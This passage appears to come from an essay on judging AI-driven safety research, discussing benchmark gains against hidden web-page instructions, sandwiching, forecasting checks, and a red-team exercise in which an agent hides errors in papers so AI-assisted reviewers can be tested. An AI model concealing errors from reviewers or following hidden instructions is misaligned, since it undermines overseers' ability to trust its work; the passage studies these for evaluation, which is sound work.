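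The main reply is that researchers can make progress on the parts they can measure. An intervention that makes a model less likely to follow hidden instructions in a web page is useful even if nobody can estimate the model's overall risk. Chen and colleagues' study supports this reply, since their agents reduced ten failures that existing benchmarks measure. But Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

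Bowkis and colleagues agree that dividing a hard task into parts helps if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. The disagreement is about how much remains after the measurable parts are done. Someone still has to decide whether the ten failures are the right ones, whether the tests represent real use, and how much success on one test makes success on another more likely. More progress on the ten benchmarks doesn't answer those questions, although it may reduce the number of ways a system could be dangerous.

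Some of this judgement can be tested against known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, as in sandwiching. They also suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project that is too recent to be in their training data. The agents would continue the work, and researchers would compare the agents' conclusions with the project's actual conclusions. To test whether agents can combine evidence, researchers could ask them to forecast groups of related events and check the forecasts against what happened.

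Another proposal tests how well reviewers find errors. One team tells an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team, the reviewers, tries to find them with AI assistance. The first team knows where the errors are, so it can count how many the reviewers miss. If the reviewers miss half, there is little reason to trust their review of a real safety assessment. Finding nearly all of them would be weaker evidence in their favor, because inserted errors, like planted flaws in models, may be unusually easy to find.
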